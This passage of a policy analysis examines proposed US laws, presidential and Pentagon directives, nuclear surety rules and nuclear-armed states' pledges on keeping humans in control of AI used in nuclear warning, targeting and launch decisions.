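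Gillibrand's bill goes furthest because it would ban AI both for executing a launch and for "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon", which is close to what Kimball wants. Planners choose many targets in peacetime, so the ban would affect ordinary staff work years before any crisis. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) calls the bill laudable but says it conflicts with military demand, since engineers expect targeting systems to go from 400 targets to 5,000, a faster rate than humans can handle. That objection is much weaker for nuclear plans that staff prepare in advance than for a conventional war.

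Gillibrand's bill would also regulate some AI that it does not ban. Before the military could deploy software that supports lethal targeting decisions, an official at least as senior as an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve it in writing. The department would first have to test the software, prepare fallback procedures and arrange to keep records. It would have to tell Congress 15 days before the first deployment, or within 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances. The people responsible for using the software would need access to the information behind its recommendations, as far as technically feasible. These rules address automation bias more directly than anything in the other bills.

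But the bill contradicts itself on nuclear weapons. Section 6 bans using AI to select nuclear targets or execute launches, while Section 3 lists both among the uses that need senior approval. The simplest reading is that the ban overrides the approval provision. A department lawyer could counter that Congress would not create a procedure for approving something illegal. Deleting one line from Section 3 would remove the contradiction.

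Slotkin and Gillibrand use the definition of AI from a 2020 law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A timer that follows a fixed rule might not count as AI under that definition. Coons and Reed avoid this gap by also covering "autonomy", which they define to include any capability that makes an action automatic.

None of the three bills gives the Secretary of Defense an explicit waiver of its nuclear launch ban. Slotkin's bill would allow waivers of up to a year for autonomous weapons, but not for nuclear launch. Coons and Reed's bill would exempt ten kinds of system from its general policy and reviews, but not from its nuclear ban. One exemption, for systems that are not weapons, might let warning or planning software avoid the bill's testing rules. The bill's nuclear ban also begins with "except as may be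 provided in another statute". Congress can always override an old law with a new one, but the phrase gives lawyers a reason to search existing laws for an exception. Unlike Section 1638, the bill would require an annual report to Congress until 2037 on how the department is applying the whole section.

All three bans bind the Defense Department or its secretary. They do not mention the President or the intelligence agencies, so they might allow the CIA to operate an AI adviser for the President.

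The table applies the texts to four imaginary programs. Its entries are inferences from the wording, since no court has interpreted any of these clauses.

| Text | Launches by itself after a warning | Carries out the President's order without crews | Recommends a strike to the President | Selects targets for war plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638(b), in force | Discourages it | Discourages it | Allows it | Allows it |
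| 2023 bill | Bars the funding | Probably allows it | Allows it | Bars the funding if the program is part of an autonomous weapon and no human controls the choice |
| Slotkin | Bans it if the program counts as AI | Bans it if the program counts as AI | Allows it | Allows it |
| Gillibrand | Bans it if the program counts as AI | Bans it if the program counts as AI | Requires senior approval; bans it if the program picks the targets | Bans it if the program counts as AI |
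| Coons–Reed and the Senate committee's draft | Bans it | Probably allows it | Unclear, probably allows it | Allows it |

### The fiscal 2027 act in December 2026

In early June, Slotkin expected the Senate Armed Services Committee to put her limits into its starting draft of the annual defense act. "Base text means there's [bipartisan] agreement," she said in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. The committee included limits, with the Republican majority's consent, but took most of the wording from Coons and Reed, according to the Arms Control Association.

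The committee extended the Coons–Reed ban to decisions to detonate a nuclear weapon, which would matter for a bomb or warhead that had already left its launcher. It did not adopt Gillibrand's ban on AI in targeting, but it added a database of failures and near misses, which could give Congress some evidence of how military AI behaves. The draft also calls for a briefing on whether to make Air Force Global Strike Command a national center for conventional-nuclear integration, the kind of mixing that Kimball fears.

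The committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9, with Gillibrand and Slotkin among those opposed. The vote was on the entire bill, which authorizes about $1.15 trillion, so it is weak evidence of how much support the nuclear clause had.

The House Armed Services Committee instead told the Pentagon to update its own directive on autonomous weapons and military AI, taking into account many of the issues in the Senate draft. The Arms Control Association describes the House version as less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon, and mentions no nuclear ban in it. If the final act followed the House version, any new limit on AI in nuclear launch would probably be in a directive that the Pentagon could later revise.

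The House and Senate versions of the FY2027 NDAA are H.R. 8800 and S. 4784, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. In the Senate, a vote to move toward debate failed 50 to 46 on July 14 because it needed 60 votes, and party leaders were still trying to bring up the bill on July 27, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

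Congress left for the midterm elections without finishing the act. On November 17, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain and politically complicated. The main obstacles were the total defense budget and possible new military action against Iran, not AI. Defense Daily reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the act and the defense spending bill at the same time.

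By early December the outlook had improved. Negotiators might release the final package within days, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, which does not mention the nuclear clause. Both chambers would still have to pass the package, as Congress has done every year for half a century. Negotiators can still drop clauses at this stage, when the White House usually lobbies for its last changes. In 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia, with White House support, got them to drop an export measure from the previous year's act.

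If Congress does not pass the act before its term ends in early January 2027, the pending bills will lapse and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, which should help because Democrats wrote all three Senate bills, though a president could still veto a ban.

### How far Congress can bind the President

Even an enacted ban could face a constitutional objection. The President's sole authority over nuclear launch goes back to August 1945. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) recounts that President Truman learned after the bombing of Nagasaki that the military planned to use another bomb on August 19. Truman told military leaders not to do so without his explicit approval. Within a year, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which allowed the President to have weapons delivered to the armed forces for whatever use the President considered necessary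 for national defense. Congress can amend that statute, but presidential control of nuclear weapons also rests partly on the Constitution, which makes the President commander in chief.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, raise armies, control spending and make rules for the armed forces. Courts usually start from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown v. Sawyer* (1952). Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against a statute, and that he can then win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit.

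Defenders of presidential power argue that Congress may not interfere with a president's command in war. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote for four justices that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". Ordering a nuclear strike fits that description well. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court held that a president must resist an attack without waiting for Congress. A president might therefore argue that a ban on AI removes a tool for defending the country when there are only minutes to respond.

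Supporters of congressional power can cite an even older case. In 1799 Congress authorized the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. The President's orders also covered ships coming from French ports, and Captain George Little seized one. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held Little personally liable because the order went beyond the limits Congress had set. Today the law prohibits cutting the number of deployed intercontinental missiles below 400 or lowering their alert level, and the Senate committee's draft would reinforce it. If Congress can decide how ready the missiles must be, it can probably require a person to act before they are launched. But Presidents may have accepted the missile rule only because they did not want to break it, so it is weak evidence of what would happen in a real conflict between the President and Congress.

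The strength of the President's objection depends on what Congress bans. It is weakest against a ban on software that launches without a presidential order, because that ban protects the President's own authority. A ban on automated execution is harder to defend if an enemy has killed the crews and only software can carry out a real order, though Congress would answer that it decides what equipment the military has. A ban on AI advice or AI target selection raises a different objection, because presidents generally claim the right to choose their own advisers. The 2026 bills reduce that conflict by binding the department and leaving the President free to consult anyone.

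Markey and Lieu have also proposed a bill that is stricter than any of these AI bans. It would forbid a president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike, whereas the AI bans mostly limit how a president may launch.

Judges are unlikely to settle the argument, which would in effect leave it to lawyers in the executive branch. In *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by members of Congress over the air war in Kosovo because they lacked standing. A nuclear launch would also be over before any court could meet.

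The Bowe Bergdahl case suggests how that might go. In 2014 the Obama administration exchanged five Taliban prisoners for Bergdahl, a captured American soldier, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. Officials argued that the notice rule would have interfered with the President's duty to protect a soldier's life. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the Pentagon had broken both the notice rule and the Antideficiency Act, but no official was prosecuted.

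A ban would therefore have most of its effect in the years before a crisis, when officials decide what to buy and build. A president who sets aside a ban on use can switch on an automated launch system only if one exists. The nuclear clauses in all three bills and in the Senate committee's draft forbid only use. Gillibrand's bill comes closest to preventing such a system from being built, because a separate section generally bars the Pentagon from developing or buying autonomous weapons.

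## What US presidential and Pentagon directives require

Congress has not passed a ban, so the rules on what officials may build and use come mostly from executive branch orders. One such order explicitly required a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, but President Trump rescinded it on June 5, 2026, after just over 19 months. No published directive appears to have replaced it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has no nuclear clause. Much older nuclear safety rules still make it hard to build an automated launch system, but they do little to restrict software that advises a president.

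### The nuclear rule of October 2024

President Biden issued the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), or NSM-25, on October 24, 2024. It ordered a framework that would list the uses of AI too risky to allow. The ninth and last prohibition in the resulting document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), barred agencies from using AI with "the intent or purpose" of taking a human out of the loop in any action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

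The word "informing" made this rule broader than Section 1638 and most of the 2026 bills, which deal mainly with making or executing the decision. Suppose a program classifies an infrared signal as a missile launch and reports an attack directly to the President's emergency conference, replacing the commander who now makes that assessment. The program has removed a human from an action critical to informing the President's decision, even though nobody has automated a nuclear launch in response. If the commander sees the program's output before giving an assessment, a human is still in the loop, however heavily the commander relies on the program.

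Biden's staff took most of the wording from a 2022 working paper in which France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep "human control and involvement" in the same kinds of action. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, quotes the promise. The framework made the promise binding on US agencies.

The framework allowed no waivers for prohibited uses, although an agency's chief AI officer could waive its risk-management practices for up to a year at a time. It did not define "in the loop". An agency that automated a step to save time, and lost a human check as a side effect, could argue that the ban did not apply because removing the check was not its purpose. Because the ban covered only use, an agency could arguably have built a prohibited system and left it switched off. The ban applied to agencies but not to the President, and a committee of deputies at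 the National Security Council could amend it.

The framework also regulated the AI it allowed. It classed software as high-impact if its output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security. A program that estimates whether an attack is real seems to fit, although the framework's examples did not include nuclear warning. By about April 2025, agencies had to assess the risks of high-impact software, test it in a realistic context, train its users to resist automation bias and list it in an annual inventory. Warning software cannot be tested in a real nuclear war, but these duties addressed Scharre's worries about decision support more directly than the nuclear ban did.

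### What June 5, 2026 changed

Trump's replacement was NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". Trump did not list that guidance, but the framework is the obvious example, since Biden ordered it by name in NSM-25. The committee's separate approval of the framework is a weak argument that it survives, because a president can overrule the committee and Trump's wording is broad.

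There is no public sign that Trump objected to the nuclear rule itself. NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, and its complaint about earlier policy is that "undue bureaucracy" slowed the adoption of AI. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds "more continuity than change" in the memorandum and approves of its emphasis on a human chain of command. But he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out.

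The general safeguards in NSPM-11 are weaker than the rule they replaced. Trump requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and holds commanders accountable for meeting their obligations. But the memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A launch system that fires unless an officer stops it could meet that definition. Commanders can also be held accountable for a launch that nobody chose to make at the time.

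The nuclear rule might be kept in the classified annex that Trump promised within 90 days to cover "sensitive national security issues", since nuclear command would be a natural subject for it. But a new rule would not have to be secret. NSM-25 also had a classified annex, and the Biden administration still published its nuclear rule. A secret rule would bind the officials who received it, but it would not reassure foreign governments, and most people who might notice a breach would not know the rule existed.

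Trump also ordered the White House budget office and an interagency committee to write a new policy for AI in national security systems, due at the same time as the annex. This policy is the framework's closest successor. It could restore the nuclear ban, but Trump did not ask for that. Biden had required his staff to list prohibited uses, whereas Trump asked for implementation and reporting requirements and for consistency with the rules for ordinary agencies.

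A third possibility is that the Pentagon copied the rule into its own policies. NSPM-11 orders departments to make their policies consistent with it, but requiring a human in the loop would not conflict with anything in the memorandum's public text. The Pentagon could therefore keep such a requirement until a secretary changed it. The October 2022 posture review contains a version of the promise, but as a statement of one administration's policy. The Pentagon's best-known directive on the subject contains no such rule.

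### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use. The current version took effect on January 25, 2023, replacing one from 2012. A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find the targets, rank them and time the shot.

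Designers of both kinds of weapon must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the Pentagon has not made clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The group also noticed that the 2023 version of the directive changed "shall" to "will", which a Pentagon official attributed to the department's style guide.

The directive does not require a human in the loop, and it sets up a procedure for approving weapons that need no operator after activation. A commander might exercise appropriate judgment hours before the weapon fires, by deciding where and when to switch it on. In June 2026, however, a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

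Under that procedure, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the earlier decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the later one. They check, among other things, that:

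- the design allows for human judgment;
- the weapon will keep to the time and area that its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask for instructions;
- engineers have made failures less likely and less harmful;
- lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review, and neither do some supervised autonomous weapons, such as guns that defend a ship or base against a salvo of missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the requirements for testing and human judgment.

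The directive requires developers to test AI in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, to look for unexpected behavior, and to test again after changing the software. NOTUS reported that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI, which is too harsh, but the directive does not set a pass mark. The Pentagon aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and the directive states that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. That standard may be sensible for a drone, but it is far looser than the nuclear requirement that no weapon may ever launch by accident.

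The directive has no clause on nuclear weapons and does not exempt them. Today's long-range missiles fly to targets that people have chosen, so they are semi-autonomous at most and need no senior review. A system that selected targets and launched nuclear missiles at them would need approval from the senior officials. They would surely scrutinize it, but the directive does not forbid them to approve it.

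Some automated retaliation might avoid the review. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows software to handle the "timing of when to fire" if an operator controls the choice of targets. If a president approved a single target list in advance and software determined only when to fire, a Pentagon lawyer could call the system semi-autonomous. This reading is strained, because timing a shot normally comes after a decision to shoot. Lowther and McGiffin's version would fit the definition less well, because it would choose among different sets of targets.

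### Warning and planning software

The directive does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It uses the definition of "weapon system" in the Pentagon's dictionary, which covers a weapon and its related equipment and personnel. Read broadly, that definition could include command software. The Air Force manages its part of NC3 as a weapon system, designated AN/USQ-225.

That label does not settle the question, because the directive covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, which it defines by how they select and attack targets. Software that detects an incoming missile does neither, so it almost certainly falls outside the directive unless engineers connect it to the weapons so closely that the two become one system.

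Whether the directive covers nuclear planning software depends on how the Pentagon classifies it. The directive lists suggesting targets to an operator and ranking them as functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. If the Pentagon treated a planning program as part of a missile system, developers would have to test it realistically and give it controls that trained operators could understand, but they would not need senior approval. The directive would not apply if the Pentagon treated the program as a separate staff tool.

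CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system, and that the Pentagon would have to update its definition to include it. Even the updated definition might not cover a program that only estimates how many US missiles would survive an attack.

Outside the directive, the Pentagon's rules on AI are less strict. In 2021 it issued a memo with six principles for responsible AI, including monitoring after deployment. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review published on October 14, 2026. The GAO surveyed officials on 10 military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's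 *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

The sample was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the tasks KJZZ describes, such as identifying targets on the battlefield, do not include nuclear command. But the Pentagon's responsible AI division, which helps teach the principles, had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts as of February, so a nuclear program that relied on the same guidance would have few people to consult.

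### The overdue rewrite

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. No new version appears to have been public by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a December 2 report on the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons, does not mention one. That is only weak evidence that none exists. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it.

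In April 2026 the military approved a related new doctrine on choosing targets but kept it from the public. Bloomberg obtained the document and described it in a story that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

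The doctrine describes a possible future for targeting in general, and Bloomberg reported nothing in it about nuclear launch. It matters here because Directive 3000.09 has no separate nuclear rule. If the rewritten directive treated monitoring as an appropriate level of human judgment, that standard would apply to every weapon it covers, including nuclear ones, unless it included an exception.

Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego, who was more concerned, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June what the department was considering and had not received a reply when NOTUS published its story. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that any policy might be outdated within six months.

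The Pentagon is also under pressure to field autonomous weapons quickly. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Its planners want it to begin operating by October 1, 2027, and wrote in a November memo that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the legislation they need. The command would handle drones and other unmanned systems, not the nuclear forces, but its deadlines give the Pentagon a reason to shorten the senior reviews. A nuclear exception would not slow that work, and a single sentence could restore the 2024 rule.

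### "Any lawful use"

AI companies could in principle set their own limits by refusing to sell their models for nuclear use. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered a policy that would require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association sees the order as a sign that the Pentagon would also reassess its own earlier restraints.

Under the order, a vendor could no longer use its contract to rule out a nuclear task that the law allows, though the order does not require the military to put AI into nuclear command. US law does not yet prohibit using AI to decide on a launch. Statutes and directives therefore matter more than they did when companies could add their own restrictions.

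The policy soon led to a conflict with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes as essentially a bar on federal contracts, although many agencies kept using Claude. The case was in federal court as of September. The ban on fully autonomous weapons would presumably have covered nuclear ones, though neither disputed term was specifically about nuclear weapons.

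NSPM-11 then turned the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. They must make sure no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. With limited exceptions, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

The Pentagon has a good argument for preventing vendors from interfering with nuclear command systems already in use. If a vendor could switch off software that helps transmit a launch order, nuclear forces might be unable to carry out a genuine order. But this does not show that a company should have to accept every lawful use before it signs a contract. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official who assesses NSPM-11 alongside Horowitz, says the memorandum leaves open who should decide what uses are acceptable. He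 wants Congress to write the revised rules on autonomous weapons into law.

### The older nuclear surety rules

The strictest rules still in force are older than the debate about AI. Pentagon Directive 3150.02 covers "nuclear surety", meaning the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. It requires "positive measures" to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, an inadvertent launch, a deliberate launch without orders from a competent authority, a loss of security, and the unauthorized arming or release of a weapon. These requirements apply whatever technology the designers use.

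A program that fired missiles by itself after a false alarm would clearly violate these standards. They leave less room for argument than the "appropriate levels" of judgment in Directive 3000.09. A defense secretary could rewrite them, but the locks, launch centers and training designed to meet them would take years to change.

However, a positive measure can be any design feature, rule or procedure that helps to meet the standards, such as a coded lock, so it need not be a human action. Many modern US warheads contain one switch that closes only when it receives a particular signal representing human intent, and another that responds to flight conditions. The first switch can check the signal but cannot detect whether a person or a computer sent it. If a president ordered officials to give a computer the launch codes and treat its messages as valid, the officials could argue that a competent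 authority had approved the launch. The phrase "positive human actions" in Section 1638 is therefore more demanding than "positive measures".

The two-person rule requires at least two authorized people to be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon or certain critical components. Each must be able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized step in the task. Similar controls protect the codes and materials that authenticate a launch order. A program cannot count as one of the two people, so replacing one member of a missile crew with software would break the rule.

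How the rule applies to replacing the whole crew is less clear. The rule exists to stop one person from misusing a weapon, so a designer might argue that it has no purpose at a post with nobody in it. Safety officials would probably reply that the designer had removed an important positive measure and needed an equally strong substitute. The rule does not apply to the President's decision.

Air Force Manual 91-119, which sets safety criteria for software in nuclear weapon systems, requires a team independent of the developer to analyze critical code for ways it could contribute to an unauthorized or accidental launch. Changes to the code require a new assessment. This analysis works best for conventional programs, because an analyst can trace what each instruction does.

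A large neural network is much harder to certify in this way. Its behavior depends on perhaps billions of numbers that no programmer chose individually. Analysts could test it many times and still not show that every input would produce a safe output, and a network that kept learning in service would no longer be the one they had approved. The rules do not ban AI by name, but they will probably keep neural networks out of the functions that arm and launch weapons as long as the Air Force applies them strictly.

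The certifiers have less reason to object to conventional code that an AI model helped to write, since they can inspect it like any other code. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's September 2026 software rules also treat AI-generated code as unverified and require a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a security- or safety-critical function. The rules exempt some classified and national security systems, so they may not cover all NC3 software.

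The surety rules mainly protect the last part of a launch, from the President's order to the weapon, and do much less to ensure that the order is wise. Suppose an AI program mistakes a satellite launch for an attack, the officers who check its output accept the mistake, and the President orders retaliation. The codes would still be genuine, two officers would be present at each launch console, and the certified software would work correctly. The 2024 framework at least required a human in the loop when software informed the President, but this is the part of the framework that no published directive clearly replaces.

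## What nuclear-armed states have promised and whether they promise the same thing

The United States still publicly promises to keep a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, though no published directive now requires it. In May 2026, about a month before Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum, his administration told the members of the Nonproliferation Treaty that this promise covers both informing the President's nuclear decisions and carrying them out. Six other nuclear-armed states have made statements about human control, but Israel and North Korea apparently have not.

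On a plain reading, all seven statements oppose letting a machine decide by itself to use nuclear weapons. Only the United States, the United Kingdom and France clearly promise anything about the steps before and after that decision.

### The texts side by side

The Arms Control Association has collected most of the wording below. The third column shows which parts of a launch each text clearly covers: informing the decision, making it or carrying it out.

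| State and date | Key words | Steps clearly covered | Speaks for | Kind of document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, June 2022 | “human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times” | Deciding; the others are unclear | One state | Defense AI strategy |
| US, UK and France, August 2022 | “human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions” | All three | Three states | Working paper for a treaty conference |
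| US, October 2022 | A human “in the loop”, required for “all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President” | All three | One state | Nuclear Posture Review |
| US and China, November 16, 2024 | “the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons” | Deciding | Two states | Summary of a leaders' meeting |
| Pakistan, 2025 | Supports “meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions” | Deciding | One state | Submission to the UN Secretary-General |
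| China, November 2025 | “all relevant weapons systems are under human control” | None by name | One state | White paper on arms control |
| India, February 2026 | “decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control” | Deciding | One state | Speech at the Conference on Disarmament |
| Russia, spring 2026 | “human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons” | Deciding; the others are unclear | One state | National report to a treaty conference |
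| US, May 2026 | “in all cases”, a human “in the loop” for “informing and executing the President's decisions” | All three | One state | National report to a treaty conference |
| France, report for 2022–2026 | Refers back to the August 2022 promise | All three | One state | National report to a treaty conference |

None of these public assurances is legally binding. The differences in wording matter most for software that does not itself decide whether to fire. A program that replaced the officer who judges whether an attack is real would break the American, British and French promise, because that judgment is critical to informing the decision. It would not break the promise Biden and Xi made, since a human leader would still choose whether to fire. A program that carried out the leader's order without launch crews would also break the first promise but not the second.

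Only the United States uses the phrase "in the loop" in its own nuclear promise. That phrase is stricter than "human control" because it rules out a launch that goes ahead unless an officer stops it.

Britain's June 2022 strategy is mainly about who gives the order to use nuclear weapons. The August 2022 joint paper added the steps that the June wording had left unclear. In its *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025), the United Kingdom said that only the Prime Minister can authorize nuclear use and that this keeps the weapons under political control. The draft's sections on doctrine and risk reduction do not mention AI. Britain probably has less reason to automate than most nuclear-armed states, because its patrolling submarines are at several days' notice to fire.

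France repeats the joint promise without changing its wording in its national report, under a heading about control over nuclear weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *National reports submitted to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* shows that France filed the report a year before the 2026 conference. At the conference, France had to defend a plan for closer nuclear cooperation with some European partners. It said it would not share the final decision, or the planning or execution of it. This assurance concerns other governments, but it divides a launch into much the same steps as the promise about machines.

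India's phrase, "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", is slightly wider than the Biden–Xi text. It could also cover decisions about when to put forces on alert and when to move weapons. But Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri used the phrase in a speech, so it may be a mistake to read it as strictly as a legal text.

Pakistan's statement is barely a promise. In its submission for the UN Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), Pakistan noted that some states had committed to human control. It supported the principle and urged all "nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. The Nonproliferation Treaty uses that term for the five recognized nuclear powers, which do not include Pakistan. However, Pakistan also endorsed the document from the 2024 Seoul summit on military AI, which uses the broader language about informing and executing.

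Whether the gaps matter depends on what a rival fears. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence hoped that pledges would reduce the fear of an AI-enabled surprise attack. If governments believe one another, the part of the pledges that all seven share does much to reduce that fear. It does little to reassure a government that fears its rival's warning software will mistake an exercise for an attack, because neither China nor Russia has clearly promised to keep a human involved in warning.

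A state's policy can go further than its promises. The United States accepted the narrow wording with China while its own posture review went further, so a joint text shows only the minimum that both sides would accept. In 2023, the first US draft of a political declaration on military AI asked governments to keep humans involved in informing and executing nuclear decisions. Kimball notes that the published version omits this. Washington may have dropped it because most of the governments it hoped would sign had no nuclear weapons.

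### How the American wording changed

Before May 2026 it was unclear whether the 2022 posture review's promise to keep a human in the loop still stood. In March, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that the department had no plans for a new review because the one from Trump's first term was sufficient, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). That earlier review was published in 2018, before the promise was made.

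The national report settled the matter, at least for the moment, because in it the Trump administration made the promise in its own name. The United States told the treaty conference that it had recently released the report and had held a side event to discuss it, so the promise also reached a foreign audience that can quote it to the administration.

The 2026 sentence is close to the 2022 one. Both apply “in all cases” and cover informing and executing the President's decisions. The 2026 version changes decisions to “initiate and terminate” the use of nuclear weapons to decisions to “initiate or terminate” it. The change only rules out an implausible reading in which the promise is limited to decisions that do both.

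The other change could matter. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision, and the 2026 report omits those four words. Suppose three actions are critical to informing the President: classifying a signal from a satellite, matching it with radar data and judging whether an attack is real. The old wording requires a human in each. A lawyer could argue that the new wording requires only one human somewhere in the process, perhaps a general who judges whether the attack is real after software has done the first two.

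But the cut could also make the promise stricter. Under the old wording, an agency could automate a step and claim that it was not critical, and the new wording removes that excuse. An official could also have just been shortening the sentence, without intending either effect. The change is therefore weak evidence of a new policy. The loss of the Biden administration's binding rule in June was much more important.

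### The Biden–Xi statement

The Biden administration spent more than a year trying to get China to make such a promise. When Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, they agreed to hold talks on AI but did not agree on nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French promise. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva later that month for their first government talks on AI. In September China declined to endorse the Seoul document.

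Two months later, in Lima, Xi agreed to a shorter version. Reporters asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, how China's position had changed. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he replied, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). He referred questions about China's reasoning to China. The Lima text omits the Seoul document's language about informing and executing decisions, which may have made it easier for Xi to accept. It was also a deal between two leaders, whereas in Seoul China would have been joining a text that many governments had negotiated.

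The two presidents made the promise without signing a document. It appears as one sentence in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), between a sentence on AI safety and one calling for a “prudent and responsible” approach to military AI. China's official summary echoed the point, according to the newspaper Dawn. The US Institute of Peace (USIP) described it as the first time China had made such a statement.

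The sentence is hard to apply because it does not define human control or mention warning, planning or launch crews. Biden and Xi also did not arrange talks on the subject or a way to check compliance. They affirmed a “need” to maintain control, which is a little weaker than saying that each country will do so.

Sullivan also made only modest claims for it. He said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but he worried about a long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on anything in either field. He thought it best to start with a simple principle and build on it, though he would not predict that China would take further steps.

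New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* dismisses the statement as "low-hanging fruit", arguing that leaders are very unlikely to give such a decision to a machine anyway. Sullivan largely agrees with the paper about the facts. If leaders would never have handed over the decision, the agreement's value depended mostly on what the two governments built on it.

The United States and China seem to have built very little on their joint sentence. Sullivan admitted in Lima that he had no assurance the Trump administration would carry the agreement forward. In July 2026 Kimball found that the major nuclear powers had still not held sustained talks on how to put the principle into practice. As of early December 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have repeated the sentence with the other, added to it or withdrawn it. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks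 of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) takes note of the sentence and urges other states to make similar declarations.

Each government has since issued its own statement. The American report of May 2026 goes well beyond the Lima sentence by covering the steps before and after the decision. China's white paper of November 2025 is vaguer. Beijing wrote that humans must take “ultimate responsibility” and must control “relevant weapons systems”, but did not name nuclear weapons in that passage. The stated purpose was to prevent “unauthorized actions”, which would not include an automatic response that leaders had approved in advance. The Lima sentence therefore remains China's clearest promise about nuclear use.

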